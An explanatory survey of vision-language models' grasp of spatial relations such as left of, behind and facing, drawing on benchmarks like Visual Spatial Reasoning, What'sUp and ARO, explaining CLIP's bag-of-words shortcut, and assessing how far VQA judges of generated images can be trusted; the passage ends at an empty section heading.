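# Whether vision-language models understand spatial relations, and how far they can be trusted to judge generated images

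## The models involved, and what counts as a spatial relation

A vision-language model (VLM) takes both images and text as input. People use VLMs to caption photographs, search image collections and answer questions about pictures. Researchers also use them to score image generators, which produce pictures from written prompts. The usual method is visual question answering (VQA), in which the VLM receives an image and a question about it and replies in words. A VLM that scores generated images this way is called a VQA judge.

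Suppose the prompt is "a mug to the left of a knife". The generator draws a good mug and a good knife but puts the mug on the right. The judge receives the picture with the question "Is the mug to the left of the knife?" and answers "yes", so the picture counts as a success.

Image generators sometimes draw the right objects in swapped positions, and some VLM judges fail to penalize the swap. *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) reports that, in experiments with small, purpose-built generators, the most common result was the right two objects in swapped order. This happened in 41.9% of pictures, while only 13.8% were fully correct. *The Plan, Not the Decoder* (Gonuguntla, 2026) tests a generator that specifies a box position for each object before it draws. Gonuguntla swapped the two boxes to reverse the layout. The share of pictures with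 the requested relation fell from 75.0% to 47.7%, as measured by an object detector (a model that draws boxes around the objects in an image and names them). Yet a judge built on BLIP, an older VLM, scored the swapped pictures higher than the originals, 0.681 against 0.618. A newer judge, Qwen2.5-VL, did detect the swap.

Showing that a VLM can tell spatial relations apart at all takes different evidence from showing that its verdicts on generated images can be trusted. Researchers can test the ability to tell relations apart on photographs with known answers. Whether the verdicts can be trusted depends on that ability, but also on whether the VLM recognises the objects, how it combines several answers into a score, and how often the generator makes mistakes.

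### Three kinds of model

Most current models that read images first cut the picture into small squares called patches. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the version that became standard. The model lists the colour values in each patch and multiplies them by a learned matrix, which gives one vector (a list of numbers) per patch. An image of height H and width W, cut into patches P pixels on a side, gives N = HW/P² vectors. Google's Gemma 3, for example, cuts an image of 896 × 896 pixels into patches of 14 × 14 (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026), which makes a grid of 64 × 64, or 4,096 vectors. After processing them, the model averages neighbouring vectors to leave 256, each covering a square 56 pixels wide.

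A list of patches doesn't record where each patch was in the image, so the model adds to each patch vector a second vector marking its place in the sequence. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that these position vectors hold no two-dimensional information when training starts, and that the network has to learn all spatial relations between patches from scratch. Whether it learns "left of" in a usable form therefore depends on whether training rewards it. Some later designs supply more spatial information. Qwen3.5, for example, keeps the two-dimensional coordinates of its image vectors inside the language model, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026).

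A contrastive model takes an image and a caption and returns a single number for how well they match. The best-known one is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and each ends in a single vector. The match score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors u and v,

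s = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which reaches 1 when they point the same way. Each training step took 32,768 image-caption pairs, raised the scores of the true pairs and lowered those of all the other combinations, more than a billion of them. A model can do well at this by matching the things a caption names while ignoring how they are arranged, which is the bag-of-words shortcut.

A generative VLM is a language model that also reads images and answers in text. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes its three typical parts: a vision encoder that produces the patch vectors, a projector that converts them into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model. In Qwen2.5-VL, the converted vectors join the words of the question in the language model's input, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains, and the model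 then writes its answer piece by piece.

The two families overlap because some generative VLMs use a contrastive model's image encoder. LLaVA-1.5, an early open generative VLM, uses CLIP's encoder, and Qwen3-VL uses a later relative, SigLIP 2, as *Counting Circuits* (2026) notes. A generative VLM may therefore start with only the image information that a contrastive encoder kept. It still has more to work with, because it receives hundreds of vectors for different parts of the image, whereas CLIP's match score uses one vector for the whole image.

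An image generator takes a prompt and produces a picture. It first turns the prompt into vectors, then uses them to guide the image it generates. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, took its text encoder directly from CLIP, as *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) describes.

Current generators are much better at placing objects than the small experimental ones above, but they still err often enough to need checking. *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 of them on prompts that describe positions from the camera's viewpoint. Seedream 5.0 placed everything correctly in 88.1% of cases and GPT-Image-2 in 84.3%. The average for all 22 was 55.1%.

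The judge that checks such pictures is usually a generative VLM. It can answer one question about the whole prompt, or several element questions, each about a single object, attribute or relation. The element questions for the mug and the knife would be whether there is a mug, whether there is a knife, and whether the mug is to the left of the knife.

### Kinds of spatial relation

A spatial relation describes where one object is relative to another. Researchers have not agreed on a list of these relations. *Visual Spatial Reasoning* (Liu, Emerson and Collier, 2022) began with 71 English expressions under seven headings. *SpatiaLab* (2026) has six categories, including size and navigation. For generated images, *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) used four: directional, proximity, depth, and comparative relations such as "bigger than". The five kinds below cover most of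 the relations used to test VLMs and image generators.

| Kind | Examples | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Directional | left of, right of, above, below | positions across the picture |
| Depth | in front of, behind | distance from the camera, in the viewer's frame |
| Support or containment | on, in, inside | contact or enclosure |
| Proximity | near, far from | distance, judged against the objects and the scene |
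| Orientation | facing, facing away from, parallel to | which way an object points |

Authors label spatial relations differently. Liu and colleagues use "directional" only for words of movement and path, such as "across" and "into", and class "left of" and "above" as "projective".

Some of these relations are harder to judge than others, even for people. A ruler laid across the picture is often enough to check "left of". Judging depth requires estimating distance, which a flat image shows only indirectly; Elfatairy and colleagues use a separate depth model for this. Judging orientation requires knowing which side of an object is its front, and some objects, such as balls, have no front. What counts as "near" depends on the objects, since a person "near" an oven stands much closer than a person "near" a train. When Liu and colleagues had several people label the same captions, disagreement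 was high for vague words such as "near" and for relations such as "in front of", where an object's own orientation can matter. It was lowest for part-whole relations and for words such as "inside" and "outside".

Directional words are also imprecise. A lamp up and to the left of a table is both above it and left of it. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts a relation as true anywhere within the half-circle centred on the exact direction, so an object 80 degrees off still qualifies. *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) handles the overlap in everyday photographs by offering only captions that exclude each other, either left and right or above and below. Elfatairy and colleagues use a program that reports no relation when the measurements are too close to call, and a prompt that asked for one then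 fails. An image near the boundary can therefore pass one test and fail another even if the models stay the same.

### The viewer's frame and the object's own frame

"Left of the chair" has two ordinary meanings, one in the viewer's frame of reference and one in the chair's own. If a chair faces the camera and a lamp stands near the left edge of the image, the lamp is to the left of the chair for the viewer but on the right for someone sitting in it. If the chair faces away from the camera, the two readings agree. If it faces the right edge of the image, its own left is the side farther from the camera, so "left" in the chair's frame is "behind" in the viewer's.

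Lee and colleagues add a third reading, from the position of another person in the scene. In their example, a ball is behind a car from the camera's position, to the left of the car from the position of a woman standing nearby, and to the right of it in the car's own frame. There is also an absolute frame, as in "north of the chair", but English speakers rarely use it at this scale. Languages also differ in which side of a ball counts as its front. English speakers choose the near side, while Hausa speakers choose the far side because they give the ball their own forward direction.

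In English, "left" and "right" tend to be used from the viewer's perspective. Liu and colleagues examined 616 true captions about left and right and found that 84% held only in the viewer's frame, 11% only in the object's frame, and 5% in both. The object's frame was more common when the caption mentioned a person (16%, against 9% otherwise).

Test designers have handled the ambiguity differently, which matters when comparing scores. Kamath and colleagues define left and right from the viewer's perspective, as does more recent work such as *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026). Liu and colleagues instead label a caption true if it holds in either frame of reference. One of their images shows a potted plant to the left of a bench, as the viewer sees it, and a caption placing the plant at the bench's right side is labelled true. A model that always used the viewer's perspective would get this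 item wrong.

Generators have serious difficulty distinguishing the viewer's left and right from an object's own. In a study by Gu and colleagues, a generator was asked for a man facing the viewer with chopsticks in his left hand, but it put them on the left of the image, in his right hand. The study's benchmark describes each layout twice, once from the camera's viewpoint and once using an object's own left and right. When the two frames pointed in opposite directions, the average generator produced the correct relation 68.5% of the time from the camera-based description and 18.8% from the object-based one. In English, the viewer's frame is the sensible default unless a prompt names another, and "left" and "right" have that meaning below.

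### Chance level and measures of agreement

Chance level is the score expected from blind guessing. It is 25% when one of four captions is correct and 50% when one of two is. *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation* reports that two VLMs from 2023 scored 26% and 28%, barely better than guessing, when choosing among four captions, such as a mug to the left of, to the right of, in front of, or behind a knife.

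Evaluating a judge's verdicts takes more than one number. The table below uses invented figures for 100 generated pictures of a mug and a knife, with people's verdicts taken as the truth.

| Invented example | Mug is left of knife | Mug is not left of knife | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge answers "yes" | 54 | 24 | 78 |
| Judge answers "no" | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right: (54 + 16) / 100 = 70%.
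- Precision is the share of "yes" verdicts that are right: 54 / 78 = 69%.
- Recall is the share of truly correct pictures that the judge accepts: 54 / 60 = 90%.
- Specificity is the share of truly wrong pictures that the judge rejects: 16 / 40 = 40%.

This judge has a yes-bias, a tendency to answer "yes" whatever the image shows. The bias is visible in its specificity but not in its recall. The judge also overstates the generator's accuracy, passing 78 pictures when only 60 are correct.

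Accuracy can flatter a judge because some agreement comes free. Cohen's kappa removes the part that chance would produce. If p is the observed agreement and e the agreement expected from the totals alone, then

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e).

Here p is 0.70. The judge answers "yes" for 78% of pictures and people do for 60%, so by chance they would both answer "yes" in 0.78 × 0.60 = 0.468 of cases and both "no" in 0.22 × 0.40 = 0.088. That makes e = 0.556 and κ = 0.144 / 0.444, or about 0.32. A judge that answered "yes" to everything would reach 60% accuracy and perfect recall on these pictures, but its kappa would be zero. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, but when Elfatairy and colleagues compared each of their human annotators with the majority of the other two, kappa was only 0.656. Where a judge gives graded scores instead of verdicts, Kendall's tau measures agreement on ranking, from −1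 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

Precision depends on the generator as well as the judge. If the invented judge, with its recall of 90% and specificity of 40%, assesses images from a generator that gets 95 in 100 right, about 97% of its "yes" verdicts will be correct. With a generator that gets 20 in 100 right, the figure drops to 27%. A VLM's score on a set of photographs is therefore not enough to determine how far to trust its verdicts on a particular generator's images.

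## How spatial understanding is tested, and how models score

### Why a test needs minimal pairs

A model can answer some spatial questions without using the picture. If asked whether a dog in a photograph is under a table or on it, a model can answer "under" because dogs in photographs are usually under tables. It can place mugs on tables and houses above water in the same way. Kamath and colleagues note that GPT-1, a 2018 language model that takes no images, scored 27 percentage points above chance on the spatial questions in VALSE, an earlier test.

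A minimal pair is two images, or two captions, that differ only in the spatial relation, such as a photograph of a dog under a table and one of the same dog on the same table. A model that always answers "under" gets one of these right, but it scores zero if the test gives credit only when both answers are right. This rule also lowers the score from random guessing. With four captions to choose from, a guesser gets both photographs of a pair right 1 time in 16 (6.3%), and all four photographs of a set right 1 time in 256 (0.4%).

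The easiest pair of images to make is a photograph and its mirror image. *Discarded or Unreachable?* uses such pairs to test left and right. Mirroring doesn't change whether one object is behind or under another, so testing those relations requires a second photograph or a computer-generated scene.

The answer format can also reveal the correct answer. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) includes a control in which models answered without the images. On one multiple-choice task with a fixed layout, a model scored 100% by always choosing the third option.

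### Visual Spatial Reasoning and What'sUp

Two tests from 2022 and 2023 are still in wide use, although the scores first published with them are now history.

Visual Spatial Reasoning, by Liu and colleagues, controls the captions. Its photographs come from COCO, a public collection of pictures with their objects outlined and named. The researchers took two kinds of object, such as a cat and a laptop, and randomly drew two photographs that each contained exactly one cat and one laptop. An annotator then completed the sentence "The cat is ___ the laptop" with a relation from a fixed list that made it true of only one of the photographs. Pairing the sentence with each photograph gave two test items. At least three other people judged every item without seeing the original label, and the researchers dropped items where fewer than two thirds of them agreed with that label. That left 10,972 items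 covering 66 relations. Two more people answered 500 of them and got 95.4% right on average.

Each sentence is initially paired with one photograph it describes correctly and one it doesn't, so the wording alone reveals little about the answer. *Discarded or Unreachable?* reports that a guesser that sees only the text scores 50.1% on the left-right items. The photographs are less well matched. The second cat is usually in a different room and pose, beside a different laptop, and a model could in principle use those differences.

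Liu and colleagues trained three VLMs of the time on 7,680 items and tested them on 2,195 others, where guessing would score 50%. LXMERT scored 70.1% and ViLT 69.3%. Both receive explicit information about where things are in the picture. VisualBERT, which does not, scored 55.2%. The researchers tested CLIP without extra training by comparing its match score for each item's caption with its score for a negated or opposite caption. CLIP scored 56.0%.

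Models did worst on captions about orientation, such as "facing away from", with average scores close to chance. Relations with few training examples were no harder than common ones, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the failures. In a second version of the test, the objects in the test items never appeared in training, and the best score fell to 63.0%. Scores on captions about nearness, which depends on the objects involved, fell from close to 75% to chance.

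Left and right were hard too, partly because the test accepts either frame of reference. ViLT scored 54.2% when the researchers trained and tested it on left-right captions alone, and 59.2% when they first trained it to predict which frame a caption used.

What'sUp, the test by Kamath and colleagues, controls the photographs as well. The researchers took 820 pictures of household objects using a tripod, in 205 sets of four. In about half the sets, the four pictures show an object on, under, left of and right of a table or chair, so "on" is as common as "under". In the others, the object is in front of, behind, left of and right of a second object on a black tabletop. The model receives one photograph and four captions that differ only in the preposition. People got all 100 sampled items right.

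None of the 18 models came close to that. The smaller of two CLIP models scored 31.0% and the larger scored 26.1%. BLIP-VQA, a version of BLIP with extra training on question answering, did best at 47.8%. Kamath and colleagues report 56% for this model in their summary, but that is an average over What'sUp and two larger sets of everyday photographs, in which each photograph has two captions. Chance on that average is 41.7%, and people score 98.8%. The same model had nearly matched people on VQAv2, a general test of questions about pictures.

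The scores look worse still when a model must get opposites right. The table shows the sets with tables and chairs.

| Model | Single photographs | Both photographs of an opposing pair | All four of a set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| XVLM 16M | 50.7% | 31.1% | 1.9% |
| BLIP-VQA | 57.8% | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| Blind guessing | 25.0% | 6.3% | 0.4% |

CLIP scores below random guessing on pairs. Random guesses vary, while Kamath and colleagues found that some models chose the same one or two prepositions for every photograph. BLIP-VQA's pair and set scores together imply that it got exactly one of the two opposing pairs right in about 85% of the sets, and almost never both.

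The scoring also made the test easier than judging generated images. The researchers asked BLIP-VQA four questions about each photograph ("Is the mug on the table?", "Is the mug under the table?" and so on) and counted the model as correct if it gave "yes" the highest probability for the right question. A model with a strong bias towards "yes" could therefore pass if its probability of "yes" was slightly higher for the right question than for the others. A VQA judge is usually asked only one such question, so the same bias directly affects its verdict.

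### What newer models score

By 2025 the simple tests were largely too easy for the strongest generative VLMs. *OmniSpatial* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 90% on earlier benchmarks covering basic position, nearness and counting. Later that year, GPT-5 reached human level on spatial relations, one category in an evaluation that drew on eight spatial benchmarks.

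Smaller models score much lower. In *Where and Why is Grounded Reasoning Useful?*, Yan, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, extra training on spatial questions, after which it scored 80.3% on 1,222 items from Visual Spatial Reasoning. That is about ten points above the best model of 2022, though on a different selection of items, and about 15 points below people. On OmniSpatial, a test designed to be harder, the same model scored 47.3%, and 51.0% after a further round of training. On SpatialMQA, a test of spatial relations that supplied some of the training questions, it scored only 57.1% after both rounds. Researchers often use open models of about this size as judges because they are cheap to run, so these scores may be a better guide to judging in practice than those of o3.

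Kong, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *LRR-Bench*, show that scores depend heavily on the task. They tested more than 20 VLMs, mostly of the GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 generation, on statements, half of which were true. For the two simplest tasks, they used pictures from the image generator Flux.1-S. Flux did not always follow the prompt, so they ran an object detector on the pictures and kept those where it gave a clear result. For the tasks about movement and rotation, they used screenshots from the video game Minecraft. Ten volunteers answered 40 items per task. Kong and colleagues rescale accuracy so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100. The table gives their scores converted back to plain accuracy, for models answering directly.

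| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an object is in a given part of the picture | 96% | 97.5% |
| Whether one object is in front of another | 95% | 95% |
| Whether three objects are in the right parts of three small pictures inside a larger one | 58.5% | 95% |
| Whether a camera keeps turning the same way | 78.5% | 95% |
| Which way a camera has moved | 58% | 92.5% |
| Which way an animal is facing | 54% | 100% |

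The tests in the top two rows are close to a VQA judge's work, since the pictures are generated and each question is about a single position or relation. The scores are encouraging, but the detector had already removed the doubtful pictures, which a judge would have to score. The third row uses the same simple positions as the first, but accuracy falls sharply when the model has to handle three of them without confusing them. Accuracy on facing direction is close to chance, as it was in 2022. Unfamiliar graphics probably don't explain this, because the models did almost perfectly on a control task about recognising Minecraft.

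Telling a model to reason before answering had mixed effects. It raised Qwen2.5-72B's score from 58.5% to 73.5% on the test with three small pictures, but lowered InternVL2.5-72B's score from 78.5% to 52% on the test with a turning camera.

Overall results are worse on SpatiaLab, a multiple-choice test from 2026, where the best model scored 54.93% and people scored 87.57%. *SpatialCORE* (2026) reports scores in six categories, with the same human average and a chance level of 25%. On relative positioning, the category closest to "left of" and "behind", people scored 91.5%, Mistral Medium 3.1 scored 61.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 56.1%. On orientation, people scored 91.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 48.0%. Several of the commercial models tested are smaller, cheaper versions, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their scores show a gap between those models and people, but don't establish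 the limit of what VLMs could do at the time.

#### The models of late 2026

Developers' own results provide little evidence about how well models understand spatial relations. In its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating items on a computer screen, but includes no test of relations between objects in photographs.

The most direct evidence comes from *Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 recent models on scenes photographed from several positions, so the models often had to combine views to answer. The table gives percentage scores for four of them.

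| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen3.8-Max | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order in depth | 89.1 | 83.3 | 70.9 | 69.1 |
| Nearness | 74.0 | 61.5 | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| Ranking distances | 61.4 | 54.3 | 65.0 | 45.7 |
| Direction, relative to the camera | 53.3 | 50.2 | 41.9 | 39.2 |
| Direction, relative to an object | 50.8 | 60.3 | 23.8 | 44.4 |

These figures are consistent with the scores above 90% on older tests. A model that can tell left from right in one photograph can still fail here because it hasn't worked out how two photographs fit together. Scores have also risen quickly. On the five tasks that Wu and colleagues class as spatial relations, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 30.2%, Claude Opus 5 averaged 51.3%, and GPT-6 Astra leads with 62.4%.

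The newest models can also fail on a single picture if it contains enough objects. Yan and colleagues built a test called BrickVision from pictures of toy-brick piles. One of its tasks is to count the bricks of one size that have a small brick resting directly on top of them. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the general-purpose models, answered 25.2% of these questions correctly, and Claude Opus 5.5, the next best, answered 16.8%. GPT-6 Astra scored 90.0% on another task in the same test, finding the piece that matches an outline, so difficulty seeing the bricks doesn't fully explain its low score on the counting task. Checking whether one brick is on another is much easier than checking every brick in a pile and keeping an accurate count.

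VLMs now judge left, right, above and below almost perfectly in clean pictures with two or three objects. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026) tested ten VLMs on simple drawn scenes of this kind, and five made no mistakes. Accuracy on "in front of" is also high when the picture is clear, at 95% in LRR-Bench. Everyday photographs are harder, at least for small models, as the 80% score on Visual Spatial Reasoning shows. Models do worst on orientation. Their accuracy was close to chance in 2022 and again in LRR-Bench, and Gemini 2.5 Flash still scores more than 40 points below people in *SpatialCORE*. Accuracy on nearness is in between, and the highest achievable score is lower because people disagree about what counts as near.

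### What "understand" could mean

Whether these models understand spatial relations depends on what "understand" means. Under the least demanding definition, a model understands "left of" if it answers minimal pairs correctly. CLIP and the other models of 2023 fail this test. Many current generative VLMs pass it, at least for basic directions in simple scenes.

Under a stricter definition, a model understands spatial relations only if its answers change correctly when the picture or the question changes. Song and colleagues tested this in two ways. In a location swap, the two objects change places and the question stays the same. In a role reversal, the picture stays the same and the question changes from "Is the mug left or right of the knife?" to "Is the knife left or right of the mug?". Both changes reverse the correct answer, and a model gets credit only if it answers correctly before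 and after the change.

LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, an older open model, scored 88.85% on single questions about the What'sUp photographs. This is not comparable with the scores from 2023, because a choice between two directions has a chance level of 50%. When both answers in a pair had to be right, it scored 81.03% on role reversals and 78.31% on location swaps. Some drop is unavoidable under this stricter scoring. But if every photograph belongs to one swapped pair, the scores imply that the model was right on exactly one photograph in about 21% of pairs, and wrong on both in fewer than 1%. Since there were only two possible answers, the model must have given the same answer to both photographs whenever it was right on exactly one. So it made nearly all its errors by repeating an answer after the objects had changed places.

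An extreme case shows why the pair score matters. Song and colleagues also gave written descriptions of the drawn scenes to the text-only language models inside some of the VLMs. Two of these language models reached 50% accuracy by answering "left" or "above" almost every time, but scored zero on both kinds of pair.

Rewording the captions can also change the result. Kamath and colleagues showed two versions of CLIP What'sUp photographs of one object behind another and had them choose between "A behind B" and "B behind A". The models averaged 52%, barely above chance. When the captions instead used "with B in the background" and its reverse, the average was 67%. CLIP's measured ability to tell front from back therefore depends on the test's wording, which means it fails the standard of consistency.

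Newer models have a related problem with consistency. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* shows models two views of an object made of coloured blocks. The models answer how many blocks there are of each colour and, separately, which colours are most common. The second answer can be worked out from the first, but for 12 open models the two agreed on only 21.6% of objects.

The researchers then trained one of those models, Qwen3.5-27B, on the counting task until it got every colour right for 68.6% of objects. On objects where its counts were correct, it named the most common colours 40.8% of the time from the images, and 99.4% of the time when it received its own counts as text. The model could draw the conclusion from its counts, but didn't use them when it answered from the images. These questions are about quantity, so they apply to spatial relations only by analogy,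 but the analogy is close. A model may locate a mug and a knife correctly and still answer a question about which is left of the other in a way that doesn't follow from those locations.

Yan and colleagues also found evidence that the answers of four VLMs depend little on the object coordinates the models write down while reasoning. Such coordinates ought to reduce "left of" to a comparison of two numbers. But when the researchers replaced each coordinate with a random one as the model wrote it, average accuracy on two tests of spatial reasoning changed by less than one percentage point. A judge's written explanation, even one that lists positions, is therefore weak evidence of how it reached its verdict.

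Training a model to write accurate coordinates did not help with spatial relations either. Yan and colleagues trained matched versions of Qwen3-VL-8B with and without coordinates. After the first stage of training, the two versions differed by no more than 1.3 points on any of six spatial tests, which is within the margin of error. After the second stage, the version trained with coordinates scored 5.5 points lower on the Visual Spatial Reasoning test. Training with coordinates did improve counting.

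In the most demanding sense, spatial understanding must transfer to new viewpoints. Someone who understands where a lamp and a chair are can usually work out how they would look from the other side of the room. The models in LRR-Bench mostly could not, since the best identified the camera's movement only 58% of the time. GPT-6 Astra is much better but uneven. Wu and colleagues had models combine several photographs of a scene into one three-dimensional layout, giving the position and size of each object in metres. They scored the arrangement, including which objects are further left, further back and higher up, separately from real distances and sizes. GPT-6 Astra scored 81.4% for arrangement and 58.7% for distances and sizes. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came second for arrangement, scored 71.3% and 41.5%.

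GPT-6 Astra can also act on spatial relations in a physical workspace. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), it controlled robot arms and moved batteries to their nearest plates in both of two attempts. It also stacked cups onto the one marked X in its only attempt. These results show that the model can do both tasks, but there were too few attempts to measure how reliably it does them.

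So GPT-6 Astra could reasonably be said to understand spatial relations in a single clear picture, but not in a whole room. The single picture matters most for judging generated images, because a judge normally sees one image from one viewpoint, and most prompts use the viewer's left and right. The judge needs to answer minimal pairs correctly, because swapped objects are a common error in generated images. It also needs to be consistent, because the wording of a question should not change whether a picture passes. Viewpoint transfer matters when a prompt specifies which way something faces or uses an object's own left and right.

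## Matching by objects alone: the bag-of-words shortcut

CLIP can recognise a mug and a knife and still fail to tell which is on the left. The way contrastive models learn explains much of this failure.

### What the contrastive loss rewards

In each training step, a contrastive model receives N images and their N captions. It computes the match score s between every image and every caption. Each image then works like a multiple-choice question with the N captions as options, and each caption like a question with the N images as options. The training loss is the average penalty over all 2N questions:

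L = −(1/2N) Σⱼ [ log( exp(sⱼⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sⱼₖ/τ) ) + log( exp(sⱼⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖⱼ/τ) ) ]

Here sⱼₖ is the score of image j with caption k. The first fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption for image j, and the second is the probability it gives to the right image for caption j. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in score affect these probabilities.

Suppose a batch has three images, captioned "a mug to the left of a knife", "a dog on a sofa" and "a bus behind a tree", and a model ignores how the objects are arranged. Its s/τ is 5 when the image contains the objects named in the caption, and 0 otherwise. For the mug picture, the right caption gets a probability of e⁵/(e⁵ + 2) = 0.987, and the penalty is −log 0.987 = 0.013. The other five questions give the same result, so learning left from right would barely lower the loss.

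If we add a fourth image, captioned "a knife to the left of a mug", two captions fit the first picture equally well by objects alone. The probability of the right one falls to e⁵/(2e⁵ + 2) = 0.497, and the penalty rises to 0.70. Training now rewards the model for learning how the objects are arranged.

Kamath and colleagues point out that a batch of about 32,000 image-caption pairs may include several breeds of dog, so a model benefits from learning "Bernese mountain dog" and not just "dog". But two captions that differ only in a preposition are unlikely to appear in the same batch. Even if a batch of CLIP's size contained one such pair of captions, ignoring the arrangement of the objects would add only about 0.00004 to the loss.

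### The ARO tests

*When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models had taken this shortcut. In an earlier, smaller test, Winoground (Thrush and colleagues), a model must match two images to two captions that use the same words in a different order. Models scored around chance. But Winoground has only 400 cases, and some also require common sense or knowledge of the world, so a wrong answer doesn't show which ability the model lacked.

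The larger benchmark, ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), has more than 50,000 cases. In the relation test, a model gets a photograph cropped to two objects and chooses between a true caption, such as "the horse is eating the grass", and the same caption with the nouns swapped. The attribute test swaps the adjectives, pairing "the crouched cat and the open door" with "the open cat and the crouched door". In the order test, the model must pick the original caption over four scrambled versions.

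| Model | Relations | Attributes | Word order, COCO captions | Word order, Flickr30k captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59% | 62% | 46% | 60% |
| BLIP | 59% | 88% | 32% | 37% |
| XVLM | 73% | 87% | 36% | 47% |
| FLAVA | 24% | 73% | 4% | 13% |
| Blind guessing | 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |

BLIP and XVLM were good at attaching attributes to objects, but no model did well on everything. FLAVA often preferred the wrong caption.

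The relation scores overstate how well the models handle spatial relations because they average 48 relations with equal weight. "To the left of" and "to the right of" make up about 65% of the test cases but count as only two of the 48. All four models scored between 49% and 52% on both.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues then asked why earlier evaluations had missed the problem. The usual evaluation was retrieval, in which a model searches a collection for the caption that matches an image, or the reverse. They repeated it after shuffling the words of every caption, so that "the grass is eating the horse" became "eating the grass horse the". In another run, they shuffled the images instead, cutting each into nine pieces and rearranging them. The table gives the share of images for which the model ranked a correct caption first.

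| Model and collection | Original | Words shuffled | Image pieces shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, COCO (5,000 images) | 50.3% | 34.1% | 28.4% |
| BLIP, COCO | 81.4% | 69.0% | 59.4% |
| CLIP, Flickr30k (1,000 images) | 78.4% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| BLIP, Flickr30k | 97.2% | 90.2% | 87.5% |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the drop in accuracy from shuffling the words marginal. That is fair for BLIP on Flickr30k, but CLIP lost about a third of its correct answers on COCO. Still, random guessing on COCO would be right about once in 5,000 tries, so the remaining accuracy shows that a model can get most of its correct answers from an unordered list of words. Contrastive training is itself a retrieval task, so a model can also reach a low training loss without using word order.

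### Training on swapped captions

If ordinary batches lack rival captions, researchers can write some. Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave CLIP extra training on COCO and called the result NegCLIP. A program swapped two nouns, adjectives, adverbs or phrases in each caption. For example, "The horse is eating the grass and the zebra is drinking the water" could become "The zebra is eating the grass and the horse is drinking the water." The altered captions joined the batch as additional wrong options, so each image was now compared with 2N captions. The researchers also added similar-looking images to each batch. As a control, they trained another copy of CLIP on COCO without either change.

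| Test | CLIP | Control | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 59% | 63% | 81% |
| Attributes | 62% | 65% | 71% |
| Word order, COCO | 46% | 36% | 86% |
| Word order, Flickr30k | 59% | 50% | 91% |
| Naming the object in a photograph (ImageNet) | 75% | 74% | 72% |

The control is good evidence that the contrastive loss explains the model's weak sensitivity to word order. More contrastive training on detailed, human-written captions made the model less sensitive to word order, while adding rival captions made it much more sensitive.

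The gains in spatial understanding are less convincing. NegCLIP still scored 50% on both "left" and "right". Its accuracy rose from 57% to 100% on "eating" and from 47% to 99% on "wearing", where the false caption describes something absurd, such as a shirt wearing a man. On "in front of" it rose from 54% to 75%, but on "behind" it fell from 56% to 29%. A model that had learned to recognise depth should have improved on both. NegCLIP may instead have learned to score captions higher when they name the foreground object first. Given a photo of a man in front of a house, it would then correctly choose "the man is in front of the house" over "the house is in front of the man", but wrongly choose "the man is behind the house" over "the house is behind the man".

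### Tests that a model can pass without the picture

A model can reject some of ARO's false captions without the image, because they are implausible ("the grass is eating the horse") or ungrammatical ("scene with remarkable a ball blue a green behind chair"). Hsieh and colleagues criticized several such benchmarks for this flaw in 2023 and built a replacement, SugarCrepe, whose false captions are fluent and make sense.

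The criticism mostly weakens the evidence from high scores. A model may score well by learning which captions sound normal, and NegCLIP was trained on false captions much like those in the order test. CLIP's low scores are harder to dismiss, since odd wording in the false captions should have made the tests easier. The criticism doesn't apply to the retrieval experiment, which includes no false captions written to mislead the model.

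NegCLIP keeps some of its advantage over CLIP on SugarCrepe. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) reports that NegCLIP scored 75% on the items with swapped words and CLIP scored 62%, where chance is 50%. So training on swapped captions teaches a model more than how to spot nonsense, though the 13-point gain is much smaller than the 40 points on COCO word order. Little of this gain carries over to spatial relations. On What'sUp, NegCLIP scored 34.4% and CLIP scored 31.0%.

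### Spatial words in web captions

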